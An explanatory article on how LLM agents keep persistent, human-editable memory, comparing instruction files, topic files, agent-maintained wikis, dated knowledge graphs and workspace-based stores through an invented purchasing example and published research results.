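# Persistent memory for AI agents that people can read and edit

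## Why a language-model agent forgets, and where its knowledge can be kept

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces text that continues it. Companies and researchers now run these models as agents, which use tools in a loop so that they can search a website, fill in a form or run a command as well as answer a question. An agent's persistent memory is information that is kept after one job ends and given to the model again when a later job begins. Some of this memory is stored in a form that people can read and correct, such as a notes file or a wiki shared by staff and agents, while some is stored in forms that only software can read.

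An agent needs persistent memory because of how its language model works. Apart from the randomness most systems use in choosing words, the model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the text in its context window, which is all it can take into account at one time. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights. When a session, or one continuous run of the agent, ends, the software discards the working text, so the next session starts with the same weights and none of the earlier text. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a debugging assistant that has to work out the layout of the code again every Monday and may well repeat the repair that broke everything three days earlier.

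In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that five carry nothing over from one session to the next. Four of these exist mainly to run benchmarks, where each task is meant to stand alone, so their lack of memory between sessions is not a defect. Many people also use the fifth, OpenHands, for everyday programming.

### An invented example

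Suppose that a company's staff order supplies through an internal purchasing site, and that an agent places the orders for them. The company, the site and the supplier are all invented. Outside the model sits a short guide with four entries:

- **E1.** Orders above 5,000 euros count as large.
- **E2.** To place an order, click "New request" at the top right, then pick a supplier.
- **E3.** A 6,000-euro order needs finance approval, because it is large under E1.
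- **E4.** Norda is the preferred supplier. (The agent inferred this from one order.)

The guide is a memory store, which is information kept outside the model that software supplies to it in later sessions. An entry is the smallest part of a store that someone can change or retire separately.

### Weights, context window, outside store

If the company raises its threshold from 5,000 to 10,000 euros, how someone updates the old figure depends on where it is stored.

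| Where the knowledge sits | How someone changes it | How someone inspects it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, or a calculated change to selected weights | Indirectly, by putting questions to the model | Until the next change to the weights |
| Context window | Supplying different text | Reading the text | Until the session ends, or until software trims the text |
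| Outside store | Rewriting, adding or deleting an entry | Reading the entry | Until a person or a program removes it |

The weights are the hardest of these to change cleanly. Knowledge-editing methods calculate a small change to the weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a range of these methods on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, making the edits one after another as an organisation would have to. With most methods, scores collapsed as the edits accumulated. AlphaEdit was the steadiest. On one 8-billion-weight model, it produced the new answer about 69% of the time but scored under 9% on questions that required the model to draw a consequence from the new fact. In the purchasing case, such a model might give the threshold as 10,000 euros when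 asked but still send a 6,000-euro order to finance.

Why should a small edit do so much harm? Ren and colleagues propose a geometrical answer. Inside the model each text becomes a long list of numbers, and across many texts these lists vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. For a direction *k*, let *c*ₖ be the shift that an edit causes and σₖ the singular value that measures how strongly *n* sample texts vary along it. The relative disturbance is then

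*R*ₖ = √*n* · |*c*ₖ| / σₖ

Where σₖ is tiny, even a modest edit overwhelms the signal in that direction, and later edits can add to the disturbance. The paper presents this as a falsifiable hypothesis. Whether or not it is correct, a simple method that left the weights unchanged and put the relevant facts in the context window beat every weight-editing method in the paper's tests. That method was slower because looking up facts and reading a longer input add time to each answer, whereas a model with edited weights runs as fast as before.

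The usual tests of an edit can also miss the damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, a preprint, applied 1,000 edits to two 7-billion-weight models. Three of the five pairings of model and method fell to the level of guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, while the check on whether the edits had taken still gave a perfect score. AlphaEdit was among the three, which sits awkwardly with its steadiness in the other study and suggests that a method's safety depends heavily on the model and the settings. In a milder case the exam score did not move at all, yet the model became worse at judging which retrieved documents to believe, and its accuracy in answering from documents fell from 0.592 to 0.471. An agent with an outside store has to make exactly that kind of judgement. (The test set conflicting documents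 against each other on every question, so it was harsher than normal use.)

Other editing methods do less harm. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes one that kept over 96% of a model's average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. With the method in *HiEdit* (2026), results on most general tasks stayed comparable to the unedited model's after 10,000 edits. Damage alone is therefore not a sufficient argument against storing knowledge in the weights, but inspection remains a problem. Nobody can open the weights, find where a particular fact is stored and check that it has been updated. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, rates storage inside the model as the weakest for auditing and deletion, and external stores as the strongest.

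Anyone with access to the text in the context window can read it, but that text lasts only for the session, and some of it may be lost even sooner. When the window fills up, software often replaces older text with a summary, then later summarises the summary. Du gives the example of an instruction never to call a production database directly, which may remain after one round of summarising but be gone by the third. A larger window delays this loss but doesn't carry anything into the next session. The key-value cache, which engineers sometimes call memory, doesn't help either. It stores intermediate results so that the model need not reprocess earlier text, and Han and colleagues point out that it normally belongs to a single session.

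An external store lasts and stays readable, but using it takes an extra step. E1 has no effect until a program copies it into the context window, and even then the agent may not act on it. At that step, the store can supply the wrong entry or a stale one, which was true or useful when someone wrote it but no longer is.

### The cycle of writing, maintaining and retrieving

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, another survey, describe the traffic between an agent and its store with three operations. In slightly simplified notation:

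*m* = *R*(*M*, *o*, *Q*)

*a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*)

*M*′ = *E*(*F*(*M*, φ))

Here *M* is the store, *o* is what the agent currently observes (a web page, say) and *Q* is the task. Retrieval, *R*, selects the relevant material *m* from the store. The model, acting as the policy π, chooses an action *a* based on the observation, the retrieved material and the task. The work produces φ, which includes tool outputs, error messages and the agent's own notes. The writing operation *F* turns some of these into candidate entries. The maintenance operation *E* then merges duplicates, settles conflicts or discards what seems useless, which gives the new store *M*′. In an agent with an outside store, the weights are part of π and no step in the cycle changes them, so whatever the agent carries forward is in the difference between *M* and *M*′.

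An agent need not run the three operations at every step. Some agents retrieve only when a task begins, and others retrieve throughout it. Du also separates systems by what controls the operations. A programmer can set fixed rules, such as deleting records after a certain number of days, the model can control the operations by calling memory tools, or further training can shape the model's memory decisions along with its other behaviour. Fixed rules are the easiest to predict and debug, but they don't adapt to the situation.

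The cycle reinforces itself, as E4 shows. An employee ordered once from Norda, and the agent recorded Norda as the preferred supplier. In the next session, retrieval brings E4 into the context window, and the agent picks Norda again. To any person or machine reviewing the history, the second order looks like evidence that Norda is preferred, even though the agent placed it because of E4.

This upkeep distinguishes memory from retrieval-augmented generation, the older technique in which a program looks up passages in a document collection and adds them to the model's input. In the classic form of that technique, the agent does not change the collection. The distinction has since blurred, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the same system is sometimes called by both names.

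### Events, facts and procedures

Researchers on agents have borrowed psychologists' terms for several kinds of human memory. Episodic memory holds records of particular events, semantic memory holds facts without the occasion on which they were learned, and procedural memory holds instructions for doing a task. Han and colleagues use these only as design terms. A retrieved "episode" is a record that somebody engineered, and the name does not imply that the machine remembers as people do.

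Du illustrates the division with an agent that handles customer returns. Each request is an event. After hundreds of requests, the agent may infer a general rule, for instance that customers who received damaged goods qualify for express replacement within seven days. That rule is a fact about policy. A script for processing a return is a procedure. When the agent handles a live case, it uses all three at once in its context window, which is therefore often called working memory.

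In the purchasing guide, E1 is a fact, E2 is a procedure, and E3 is a fact that somebody derived from E1. E4 is written as a fact but is based on a single event, the order from Norda, which the guide does not record separately. Designers call the step from events to facts consolidation, a word that also covers merging and summarising entries to keep a store short and orderly. The step is sometimes reasonable. Du imagines a user who corrects the format of a date on three separate days, from which an agent might conclude that the user prefers to put the day before the month. One order is weaker evidence than three corrections, but once the store holds only the conclusion, a reader cannot tell which kind of evidence it came from.

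The kinds of knowledge also go wrong in different ways. A correct record of an event, such as an order from Norda on a particular day, stays correct. A fact can stop being true when the company changes its policy. A procedure can fail even if no policy has changed, for example because a web designer moved a button. Mixing them in one list makes it harder to know which entries need checking, and against what.

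### Origins in 2023

Neural networks with trainable external storage date from about 2014, but the stores that agents use today descend mostly from four systems of 2023. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) simulated a town of 25 characters over two days of game time and recorded each character's experiences as sentences in a "memory stream". A retrieval program ranked the sentences by relevance, recency and importance, and the model periodically drew more general conclusions from them and added these to the stream. Reflexion had an agent write a critique of its own attempt at a task and consult it on the next try. Du reports that it solved 91% of a set of programming problems, against 80% for GPT-4 without it. Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, saved each routine that worked as runnable code with a plain-language description, and the same survey reports that it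 advanced through the game's technologies 15.3 times faster than earlier agents. In *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), the model called functions to move text between its context window and outside storage, an idea borrowed from the way operating systems move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its disk. MemGPT raised GPT-4's accuracy on questions about earlier conversations from 32.1% to 92.5%, though the comparison favoured MemGPT, which could search the full history while plain GPT-4 had only a lossy summary. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) divides the field's development into storing records, reflecting on them and abstracting strategies from many of them.

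### Persistent, editable and shared

People often use these words together, and a store can have one of the properties without the others.

A store is **persistent** if its contents outlast the session and later sessions can use them. Some of the benchmark agents in Rombaut's study write a full log of each run to disk, but no later run reads the logs, so those agents have no persistent memory by this definition.

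A store is **editable** if a person can find a single entry and change its text without changing the others, and later sessions then receive the new text instead of the old.

A memory store is **shared** if people and agents both read and revise it, which makes it a shared knowledge artifact. A file of project instructions that developers write and the agent only reads is persistent and editable but not shared. Rombaut does not count such files as memory because the agent never updates them. Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, gives the model a tool for adding notes to a text file in the project. Developers can revise the same file, so it is shared.

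A chat service might keep old conversations and feed them into new ones, but let the user only delete a conversation, not change it. Its log is persistent but not editable. A user who finds one false sentence must either leave it there or delete the whole conversation, including everything true in it. Adding a correction doesn't help much, because the log then contains both statements and a later search may return only the false one.

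A fine-tuned model, one trained further on a chosen set of examples, is persistent. Suppose the company trained its agent on a thousand purchasing examples that assume the 5,000-euro threshold. Someone can correct the file of examples line by line, but the model changes only after another round of training. Even then, the only way to find out whether the old threshold is gone is to test the model on many orders.

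Text with a numerical index is the case most likely to mislead. Many stores convert each entry into a vector, a list of numbers that places entries with similar meanings close together, and retrieve the entries nearest to the current query. No person can read the vector, but if the store also keeps the original sentence and places that sentence in the context window, a person can read and correct the entry like any other. The software must compute a new vector after each correction, or a search for what the entry now says may never find it.

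## Forms an editable memory can take

The purchasing guide's four entries would fit on half a page, so almost any memory store could hold them. Designs for editable memory differ mainly in how a person's correction reaches the agent before its next order. In some, the person types the new figure into the text that the agent will read, while in others the person tells a model about the change and the model decides what to rewrite. The number of entries also matters, because a way of finding entries that works for four may fail for four thousand.

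### One file, loaded at the start

The simplest store is a text file that software copies into the context window when a session begins. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads a file named CLAUDE.md. Many other coding agents read AGENTS.md, an open format. According to its website, *AGENTS.md*, more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. Both files use Markdown, plain text with simple marks for headings and lists.

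People write most of the file's content. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a line is worth adding when Claude repeats a mistake or when a developer types the same correction as last session. Developers can also ask Claude to add the line, which makes the file a shared artifact.

The agent doesn't need to search for an entry, because the whole file is already in its context window. But when there is more than one file, their instructions can conflict. Claude Code loads every CLAUDE.md file in the folder where the developer started it and in the folders above, from the most general to the most specific. Under the AGENTS.md convention, the file nearest to the code being changed takes precedence over other files, and a request typed by the user overrides them all. Suppose a company-wide file still gives the approval threshold as 5,000 euros, but someone has corrected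 the purchasing team's own file to 10,000. Under the AGENTS.md rule, the agent should use 10,000 because the team's file is nearer. Claude Code loads both figures, and Anthropic warns that Claude may pick between conflicting rules arbitrarily. In a large project, an old figure can remain in many places. OpenAI's main code repository had 88 AGENTS.md files when the format's website counted them.

A correction takes effect at the start of the next session, or sooner if Claude Code summarises the current session to free space, because it then rereads the project's main file from disk. Claude Code supplies the file as a message from the user, which Claude doesn't always follow, especially where the wording is vague. For anything that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that the software runs at a fixed point regardless of the model's output. A hook could enforce E3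 by stopping any large order that lacks finance approval, but someone would then have to keep the threshold correct in both the script and the guide.

As the file grows, the agent follows it less reliably, so Anthropic advises developers to stay under 200 lines. Splitting the text into imported files doesn't help, because the imports also load at the start. Rules limited to certain file paths do help, because they load only when Claude works on matching files. The contents also become harder to trust as the file grows. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after AGENTS.md, describes the main problem with memory files as the slow buildup of old decisions, debugging notes and guesses alongside current guidance. A reader can still understand every line but can no longer tell which ones to rely on.

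Claude Code strips HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before loading it, so that maintainers can leave each other notes without using up the context window. If someone put the remark on E4 (that the agent inferred the preference from one order) in such a comment, staff would see it but the agent would see only the preference.

### Topic files behind an index

Claude's chat product stores its memory in many short files. It used to build one summary of the user's conversations and update it every 24 hours. Since 25 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude has saved separate topics during a conversation, and users can see all of them in the settings.

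A user can read, change or delete each topic. To change one, the user opens it and describes the edit in a prompt box, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. Claude, rather than the user, writes the new wording, so a careful user would reread the topic afterwards. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who corrects an employer's old name in one file, after which every conversation uses the right name.

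Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two limits on this control. Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the topics that Claude drew from it, so the user has to find and remove those separately. On company accounts, the audit log leaves out members' edits to their own memory, so an administrator can't use it to tell whether a member or Claude added a false statement to a topic.

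Anthropic's guide for chat users does not explain how Claude chooses which topics to bring into a conversation, but the company does document how a related Claude Code feature, auto memory, works. Claude keeps notes for itself in plain text files on the developer's machine. At the start of each session, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, MEMORY.md, whichever limit comes first. Claude opens the more detailed topic files only when it judges that it needs them. It therefore sees a correction to the index in the next session, and a correction to a topic file the next time it opens that file. Developers who build their own agents can set up a similar folder with a memory tool, for which Anthropic defines commands to view, create, replace, insert, delete and rename.

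The index keeps the starting text short, but it can contain errors that the files it describes do not. For example, E1 and E3 might be in a topic file on approvals, which the index describes as "rules for orders above 5,000 euros". If an employee changes the figure to 10,000 in the topic file but not in the index, the agent reads the old figure in every session and the new one only when it opens the file. If the index is long, Claude does not see any line past the cut-off at the start of the session, so it may never learn that the file listed there exists.

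In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such stores over 25 sessions with each of 20 simulated users. Later requests left out facts and procedures the user had already explained. With Claude Code's memory, the agent succeeded in 20.60% of sessions overall. Memory was the main obstacle, since on tasks that involved operating applications, the success rate rose from 22.44% with Claude Code's memory to 83.90% when the researchers supplied exactly the right memories.

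In an audit of three other systems, the agent lacked a needed entry in 40.2% of memory failures in early sessions and 27.1% in late ones, when the histories were longer. In the other failures, the agent had the relevant entries but not the connection between them, or it retrieved a plausible entry that did not apply. An agent whose store kept facts about the user apart from procedures showed the same weakness. It completed about 84.6% of the required steps when a task drew on one kind of memory, and 77.9% when a fact about the user changed which procedure was right. Dividing a memory into topics makes each piece easy to edit but leaves no obvious place to record how the pieces relate.

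### A wiki that the agent maintains

A wiki records those relations as links between pages. In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *LLM Wiki*, a pattern for a wiki that a language model writes and a person reads. A folder holds the original documents, which the model never changes. The model uses them to write linked Markdown pages on people, concepts and topics. It also keeps an index with one line for each page and a chronological log of each operation. A separate file contains the rules for laying out pages and handling new material.

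When the person adds a source, the model reads it, writes a summary page, revises related pages and updates the index and the log. Karpathy estimates that a single source might affect 10 to 15 pages. To answer a question, the model reads the index and then opens the pages that look relevant. It can save a good answer as a new page. From time to time, the person asks for a health check (linting), in which the model looks for contradictions, outdated claims and pages that no other page links to.

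In *Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory*, part of the Agentic AI Foundation's series on agent memory, Angie Jones (2026) uses such a wiki to plan conferences, with pages for speakers, sessions, events and trends. One of her maintenance rules tells the agent to keep single-event observations separate from knowledge that holds across events. A rule like that would have kept E4 out of the purchasing guide if the agent had followed it. Nous Research supplies the same three-layer layout as a ready-made skill for its Hermes agent.

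Anyone can edit a wiki's pages, which are ordinary text files, and the next question that leads the model to an edited page will return the new text. In Karpathy's division of labour, however, the model owns the pages. Suppose an employee changes the 5,000 in E1 to 10,000 while the old policy memo is still among the sources. The next health check will find that the page disagrees with the memo, and the model may well restore the old figure. It is safer to add the new memo as a source and let the model update E1, E3, the index and the log. The employee should then read the result, because the model chose what to rewrite.

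Karpathy argues that people abandon wikis because the work of maintaining them grows faster than their value, and that a model removes nearly all of that work. Some of his readers doubt this. One asks in a comment on the proposal how to keep nuance from being lost, and invented claims from being accepted as fact, when a model repeatedly rewrites the same page. The Agentic AI Foundation similarly expects that pages will go out of date, that some will contradict each other, and that summaries will drift from their evidence. Because the raw sources stay unchanged, a person can at least trace a doubtful claim back to its source if the page names that source.

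Checking for contradictions becomes the hardest task as the memory grows. A full comparison of *n* pages involves *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 44,850 for 300 pages and about 28 million for 7,500. Another commenter avoids this by comparing each new source only with the 8 to 15 pages it touches. A simple script then blocks further additions until a person has settled any serious conflict. Later checks cover the pages that have changed and their neighbours in the web of links. The commenter concedes that if two old pages never fall in the same neighbourhood, a contradiction between them can go unnoticed until someone runs a full comparison.

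Finding pages also gets harder. Karpathy says an index works well at about 100 sources and hundreds of pages, and both he and Jones recommend search tools beyond that. One user reports running about 7,500 notes on a fleet of servers with a search index that refreshes every ten minutes, so a correction can take that long to become searchable. The same user reports that an automatic linking pass reduced the share of notes with no incoming links from about 31% to about 19%.

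### Facts with dates

When an employee overwrites the threshold of 5,000 with 10,000, the guide no longer shows the old value or when it changed. A temporal knowledge graph keeps the old value and the time of the change. In a knowledge graph, nodes represent things such as a company or a supplier, and edges between them represent facts. The best-known version for agents is Zep, whose graph software is called Graphiti.

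As *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes it, Graphiti keeps the raw messages in one tier, the entities and facts extracted from them in a second, and summaries of related clusters in a third. Each edge carries four times. Two of them concern the world: `t_valid`, when the fact became true, and `t_invalid`, when it stopped being true. The other two concern the store: `t'_created`, when it took in the fact, and `t'_expired`, when it ceased to treat the fact as current. For an edge and a moment τ,

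the fact was true at τ if `t_valid` ≤ τ < `t_invalid`

the store treated it as current at τ if `t'_created` ≤ τ < `t'_expired`

Suppose the company raised its threshold on 1 March and nobody told the agent until 20 March. The old edge then has a `t_invalid` of 1 March and a `t'_expired` of 20 March. If the agent sent a 6,000-euro order to finance on 10 March, an auditor can see that it broke the new policy but followed what the store held. The agent worked from a stale entry for the 19 days between the two dates. An ordinary timestamp can't show this. The memory stream in *Generative Agents* attached a time to each record, but *Time and Space* (2026) points out that the time a fact was recorded doesn't show the period in which it was valid.

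A model writes the entries by extracting entities and facts from each new piece of text the software passes to it. If a new fact contradicts an old one, the system keeps the old edge but marks it as no longer valid, which *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) calls temporal invalidation. A person therefore normally corrects E1 by submitting a sentence about the new threshold and relying on the model to recognise which edge it replaces. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), extraction and indexing run in the background, so the change takes effect when they finish. An edge can easily express a fact such as "Norda supplies paper", but this form suits procedures such as E2 poorly because E2 is a sequence of clicks whose order matters.

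Zep finds facts by combining search by meaning, search by keyword and a walk along the edges of the graph. It then gives the model the selected facts with their dates. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026), which presents a competing system, criticises Zep for ignoring time during retrieval. Both descriptions can be right if the dates accompany the results but don't affect which results are selected. A query about today's threshold might then return both figures, and the model would have to read the dates correctly.

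Extraction errors are the main hazard. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* draws this lesson from HippoRAG, another graph memory, where many mistakes now come from extracting entities rather than searching the graph. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti on 385 cases that required a system to replace or forget information. Graphiti's best score in any scorable category was 24%, on facts with time limits, and it scored 13% where a new statement replaced an old one in different words. Stores that kept the original text scored between 82% and 100% in most categories. The test is the paper's own, and it puts Graphiti at a disadvantage because the cases probe exact wording, while Graphiti's search returns facts that the model has rephrased. But anyone checking an entry faces the same problem, because the edge contains the model's version of what someone said. Graphiti does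 attach the original messages, and a reviewer should check the entry against them.

Qin and colleagues' benchmark gives some independent evidence. The agent succeeded on 18.41% of the tasks that involved operating applications when it used Zep, and on 15.12% when it used plain keyword search. But on direct questions about stored memories, Zep scored 1.43% and keyword search scored 22.14%. The systems that need a model to process memories used a fairly small one, with 9 billion weights, and a stronger model might extract facts better.

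In an issue filed in January 2026 and reported by the Agentic AI Foundation, a Graphiti user found that the software dates relations but can overwrite a node's attributes, which erases some of the history. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that few works on graph memory deal with deleting edges, keeping versions of nodes or deciding who may rewrite a relation. Newer designs address some of these gaps. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists APEX-MEM, which only adds records and works out the current state when a question arrives, and TOKI, which keeps overridden facts for audit.

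### A workspace that people already use

All these stores depend on somebody opening a memory file or settings page, which busy people may not bother to do. cotomi Act, a browser agent from NEC, puts the memory inside applications that staff would use anyway. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace with a task board, a calendar of past activity and a wiki of rules and conventions, where an employee who ticks off a task also updates the agent's memory.

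Most entries begin as page visits, actions and periodic screenshots, which a browser extension records if the user consents. Software removes repeated observations, and a language model groups the rest into episodes, summarises each one and turns the summaries into tasks, wiki pages and calendar entries. It also masks personal data before anything reaches the workspace. In a blind comparison over 50 browsing sessions, two annotators found the results more accurate and coherent when the model, rather than fixed rules, determined where an episode ended and how much to abstract.

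The agent finds entries with a search tool, and the model decides whether to use it. Users edit entries in the ordinary interface, and an edit takes effect the next time the agent searches. In NEC's demonstration, the presenter changes a task's priority or adds notes to it, then asks the agent to pick the most important task it can help with. The agent can also propose changes to the task board, such as marking a task complete, but the user has to approve each one.

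The wiki in this system is meant to hold approval workflows and preferred vendors, the subjects of E3 and E4. Learning from observation can lead to the mistake in E4, since an agent that watches one order to Norda cannot see why the employee chose it. Oyamada and colleagues expect the pipeline to filter out such accidents by giving more weight to frequent behaviour, and they rely on users to remove whatever gets through. Frequency is an imperfect guide, though, since an employee may order from the same supplier for months because the other supplier's page is broken.

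The paper reports success on 80.4% of a set of tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of work on websites, but those tasks need no knowledge of an organisation and so say little about the workspace. A second study tests the memory itself. It uses WorkArena-L1, a set of routine office tasks in the business software ServiceNow, such as filtering lists, filling in forms and ordering from a catalogue. The researchers turned records of earlier work into wiki pages in three formats:

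- a **trace**, the full record of what happened;
- a **script**, the steps of the procedure;
- an **insight**, a short abstract summary.

They divided the tasks into six categories and added the pages one category at a time, up to about 277 pages. They repeated this in six random orders and averaged the results so that the order of the categories wouldn't decide the outcome.

With no pages, the agent succeeded on about 51% of tasks. Success generally rose as pages accumulated, by up to 10 percentage points. Traces lowered the success rate by 2 points when only one category was covered, but gave the best results once coverage was high. The initial drop may have occurred because an agent with a task outside the covered category retrieved a long record of an unrelated job and was confused by it, though the study did not test this. Scripts and insights were steady throughout. Oyamada and colleagues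 consider full traces impractical at scale despite their higher peak success rate. Scripts also suit a person who has to make corrections, since eight numbered steps are easier to check than a complete browsing record.

Catalogue orders improved most. The agent completed about 75% of them before the wiki contained any scripts for them, and about 99% once the researchers had added 48 scripts. The gain appeared in all six orderings, from starting points between 65% and 90%. This shows that an agent benefits from instructions for the specific task it is doing. Because the scripts covered every type of catalogue order in the test, the result doesn't show whether instructions for one type help with another.

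The study did not test every part of the system that the paper describes. Its "user behaviour" consisted of an agent's successful runs, whereas real employees make mistakes, get interrupted and wander off. Oyamada and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the effect of such noise. The experiment also included no human editing, so it did not compare pages corrected by a person with pages left as the pipeline wrote them. The claim that users will keep the workspace accurate therefore rests on the design alone. The study did not let the store age or grow over months of use, either.

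### The five designs compared

| Design | Who writes entries | How the agent finds them | How a person corrects one | When the correction applies | What fails with growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md) | Mostly people | The whole file loads at the start | Edits the text | Next session | The agent follows long files less reliably; old and new rules mix |
| Topic files (Claude's memory) | Mostly the agent | Through an index, in Claude Code | Describes the change to Claude, or edits the file in Claude Code | Next conversation, or the next time Claude opens the file | The index gets too long or disagrees with the files; connections between topics get lost |
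| Wiki (Karpathy) | The agent, from untouched sources | Index, then pages; search in large wikis | Adds a source or instructs the agent; can edit pages by hand | When the agent next reads the page | Pages drift from sources; full checks become expensive |
| Dated graph (Zep/Graphiti) | A model, by extraction | Search by meaning, keyword and graph links | Submits a new statement | After background processing | Extraction errors; old and new facts compete in search |
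| Work application (cotomi Act) | The agent, from observed work, and people | A search tool, when the model chooses to use it | Edits or approves in the application | Next search | Untested; depends on users tidying as they work |

An instruction file delivers a person's own words to the agent most reliably, but it holds the least. Larger stores get their capacity by having a model write, sort or rephrase the entries, so anyone who corrects an entry needs to check what the model did with the correction.

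### Memory that nobody can read

Some researchers would store the memory in a form other than text. The 2025 survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues lists two forms besides text. Latent memory consists of learned lists of numbers that go directly into the model's internal calculations, and parametric memory is stored in the model's weights.

An agent that stores its memory as text has to process the same sentences again in every session, and each sentence takes up space in the context window. Latent memory instead uses a compact list of numbers, which can stand in for a much longer passage. These numbers are the content itself, unlike a numerical index, which only helps to locate a text. They can also record things that are hard to put into words, such as how a page looks after an order has gone through. Training can make them useful for later tasks without requiring them to form sentences.

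A latent store has no separate entries to edit, so an employee can't find the 5,000 and replace it. Someone would have to correct the original text and regenerate the store's numbers, which works only if the company kept the text. Deleting a whole block is possible, but that also removes everything else in the block. Changing models may also force the company to rebuild the store, because the numbers have meaning only for the model that learned to use them, whereas a new model can read an old Markdown file.

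When knowledge is in the weights, the agent doesn't have to search for it, so it cannot overlook an entry or retrieve the wrong one. The methods in *EngramEdit* and *HiEdit* also do less damage than most weight updates. But correcting the weights takes a calculation that most employees could not perform. An employee can delete E4 from a file with one keystroke, but removing it from the weights means changing an unknown set of numbers until the agent stops favouring Norda, and then testing whether it still orders from Norda when Norda is the right choice.

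Training can also improve a memory without storing the facts in the weights. Qin and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to manage a memory kept in Markdown, with separate files for the user, events and skills, and an index linking them. During training, they compared the model's files with a correct version and rewarded it for putting the right information in the right place. The agent then succeeded in 40.78% of sessions, about twice the rate with Claude Code's memory. On eight of the test histories, the full method averaged 43.1%, compared with 23.5% for a version trained on content alone, without regard to placement.

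The result favours the trained manager because the benchmark's builders knew what the correct files should contain after every session and could use them as an answer key, which a company could not easily do. Most of the rival systems had no training on tasks of this kind. Memory-R2, another system with a trained manager, did little better than Claude Code on tasks that involved operating applications (22.93% against 22.44%). Even so, the experiment shows that a manager can learn its skill through training and still write entries that people can read. A person who corrects the threshold in the file still cannot edit the manager's weights to fix the learned behaviour that produced the wrong figure.

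## How an agent's own updates lose true entries and keep false ones

Except for instruction files, which people mostly write by hand, the designs in the last section leave much of the updating to a model. The model can delete a true entry or make it vaguer, and it can keep a false one that the agent will continue to retrieve. Preventing one of these errors tends to make the other more likely. For example, a store that never discards anything loses no detail but keeps every out-of-date figure.

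### Add, merge, replace, retire

Four operations cover what a model or a person can do to the entries in a store:

- **Add** writes a new entry and leaves the others alone. The agent might add an E5 to the purchasing guide: "Norda delivers only on weekdays."
- **Merge** turns two or more entries into one. E1 and E3 could become "Orders above 5,000 euros need finance approval."
- **Replace** changes the text of an existing entry, as when someone changes the 5,000 in E1 to 10,000.
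- **Retire** takes an entry out of use. Software can delete the entry or revoke it, which removes it from normal retrieval but keeps it on record.

If the agent only adds entries, the old threshold stays in the store beside the new one. Merging can lose a condition. If the model combines E1 and E3 as "Large orders need finance approval" and drops the originals, the new entry is true, but the guide no longer defines a large order. Replacing an entry destroys its old text unless the software keeps a copy, so a mistaken replacement can erase a correct figure. Retiring a true entry does similar harm, although revocation makes it easier to undo.

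Many systems give the model the whole store along with the latest experience and ask it to write a new version, rather than carrying out these operations one at a time. The model may then add, merge, replace and retire dozens of entries in a single step, without any record of which ones it dropped.

### How one rewrite can erase a store

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, October 2025) describes a case in which a model rewrote its memory and an agent's accuracy fell. The paper tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model maintains a collection of strategies and code snippets, on AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. At step 60, the collection was 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the collection as 122 tokens, and accuracy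 fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same agent achieved with no collection.

When a model rewrites its whole memory, it deletes any entry it doesn't write out again. Models also tend to shorten long texts when they rewrite them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call sudden loss of this kind "context collapse" and distinguish it from a slower "brevity bias", in which repeated revision produces short, generic advice. Brevity bias might reduce a purchasing guide to the correct but unhelpful advice to follow company policy when placing orders.

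Their own system, ACE, keeps entries by default. It stores knowledge as a list of short items, each with an identifier and two counters for how often the item helped or misled the agent. The system has three roles, all filled by the same model in the main tests. The Generator attempts a task and marks the items that helped or misled it. The Reflector draws lessons from the attempt. The Curator turns those lessons into a few new or corrected items, which an ordinary program merges into the list. No language model rewrites the whole list, so items that are not mentioned stay as they were.

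On AppWorld, the base agent averaged 42.4% across the benchmark's four scores, compared with 51.9% with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 59.5% with ACE. Neither method received the correct answers, but both could learn from signs such as whether code ran. Because the model wrote only the changes, ACE spent 91.5% less time on updates than Dynamic Cheatsheet on a test of labelling terms in financial documents.

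Editing item by item protects old entries, but new ones can still be false. The financial test had no code to run, and without correct answers to learn from, ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. With the answers, it raised accuracy to 76.7%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the method depends on reliable feedback. When a fact changes, ACE's clean-up step could also delete the current version and keep the old one. It removes near-duplicates by comparing the items' vectors, and two versions of E1 that differ only in the figure would have very similar vectors. Similarity alone can't determine which version is current.

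### What happens when a model keeps revising its lessons

A memory store can also get worse gradually, over many revisions. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models draw lessons from records of past tasks and then repeatedly revise them. To rule out poor source material as the cause of any decline, they used records of successful attempts or supplied correct solutions.

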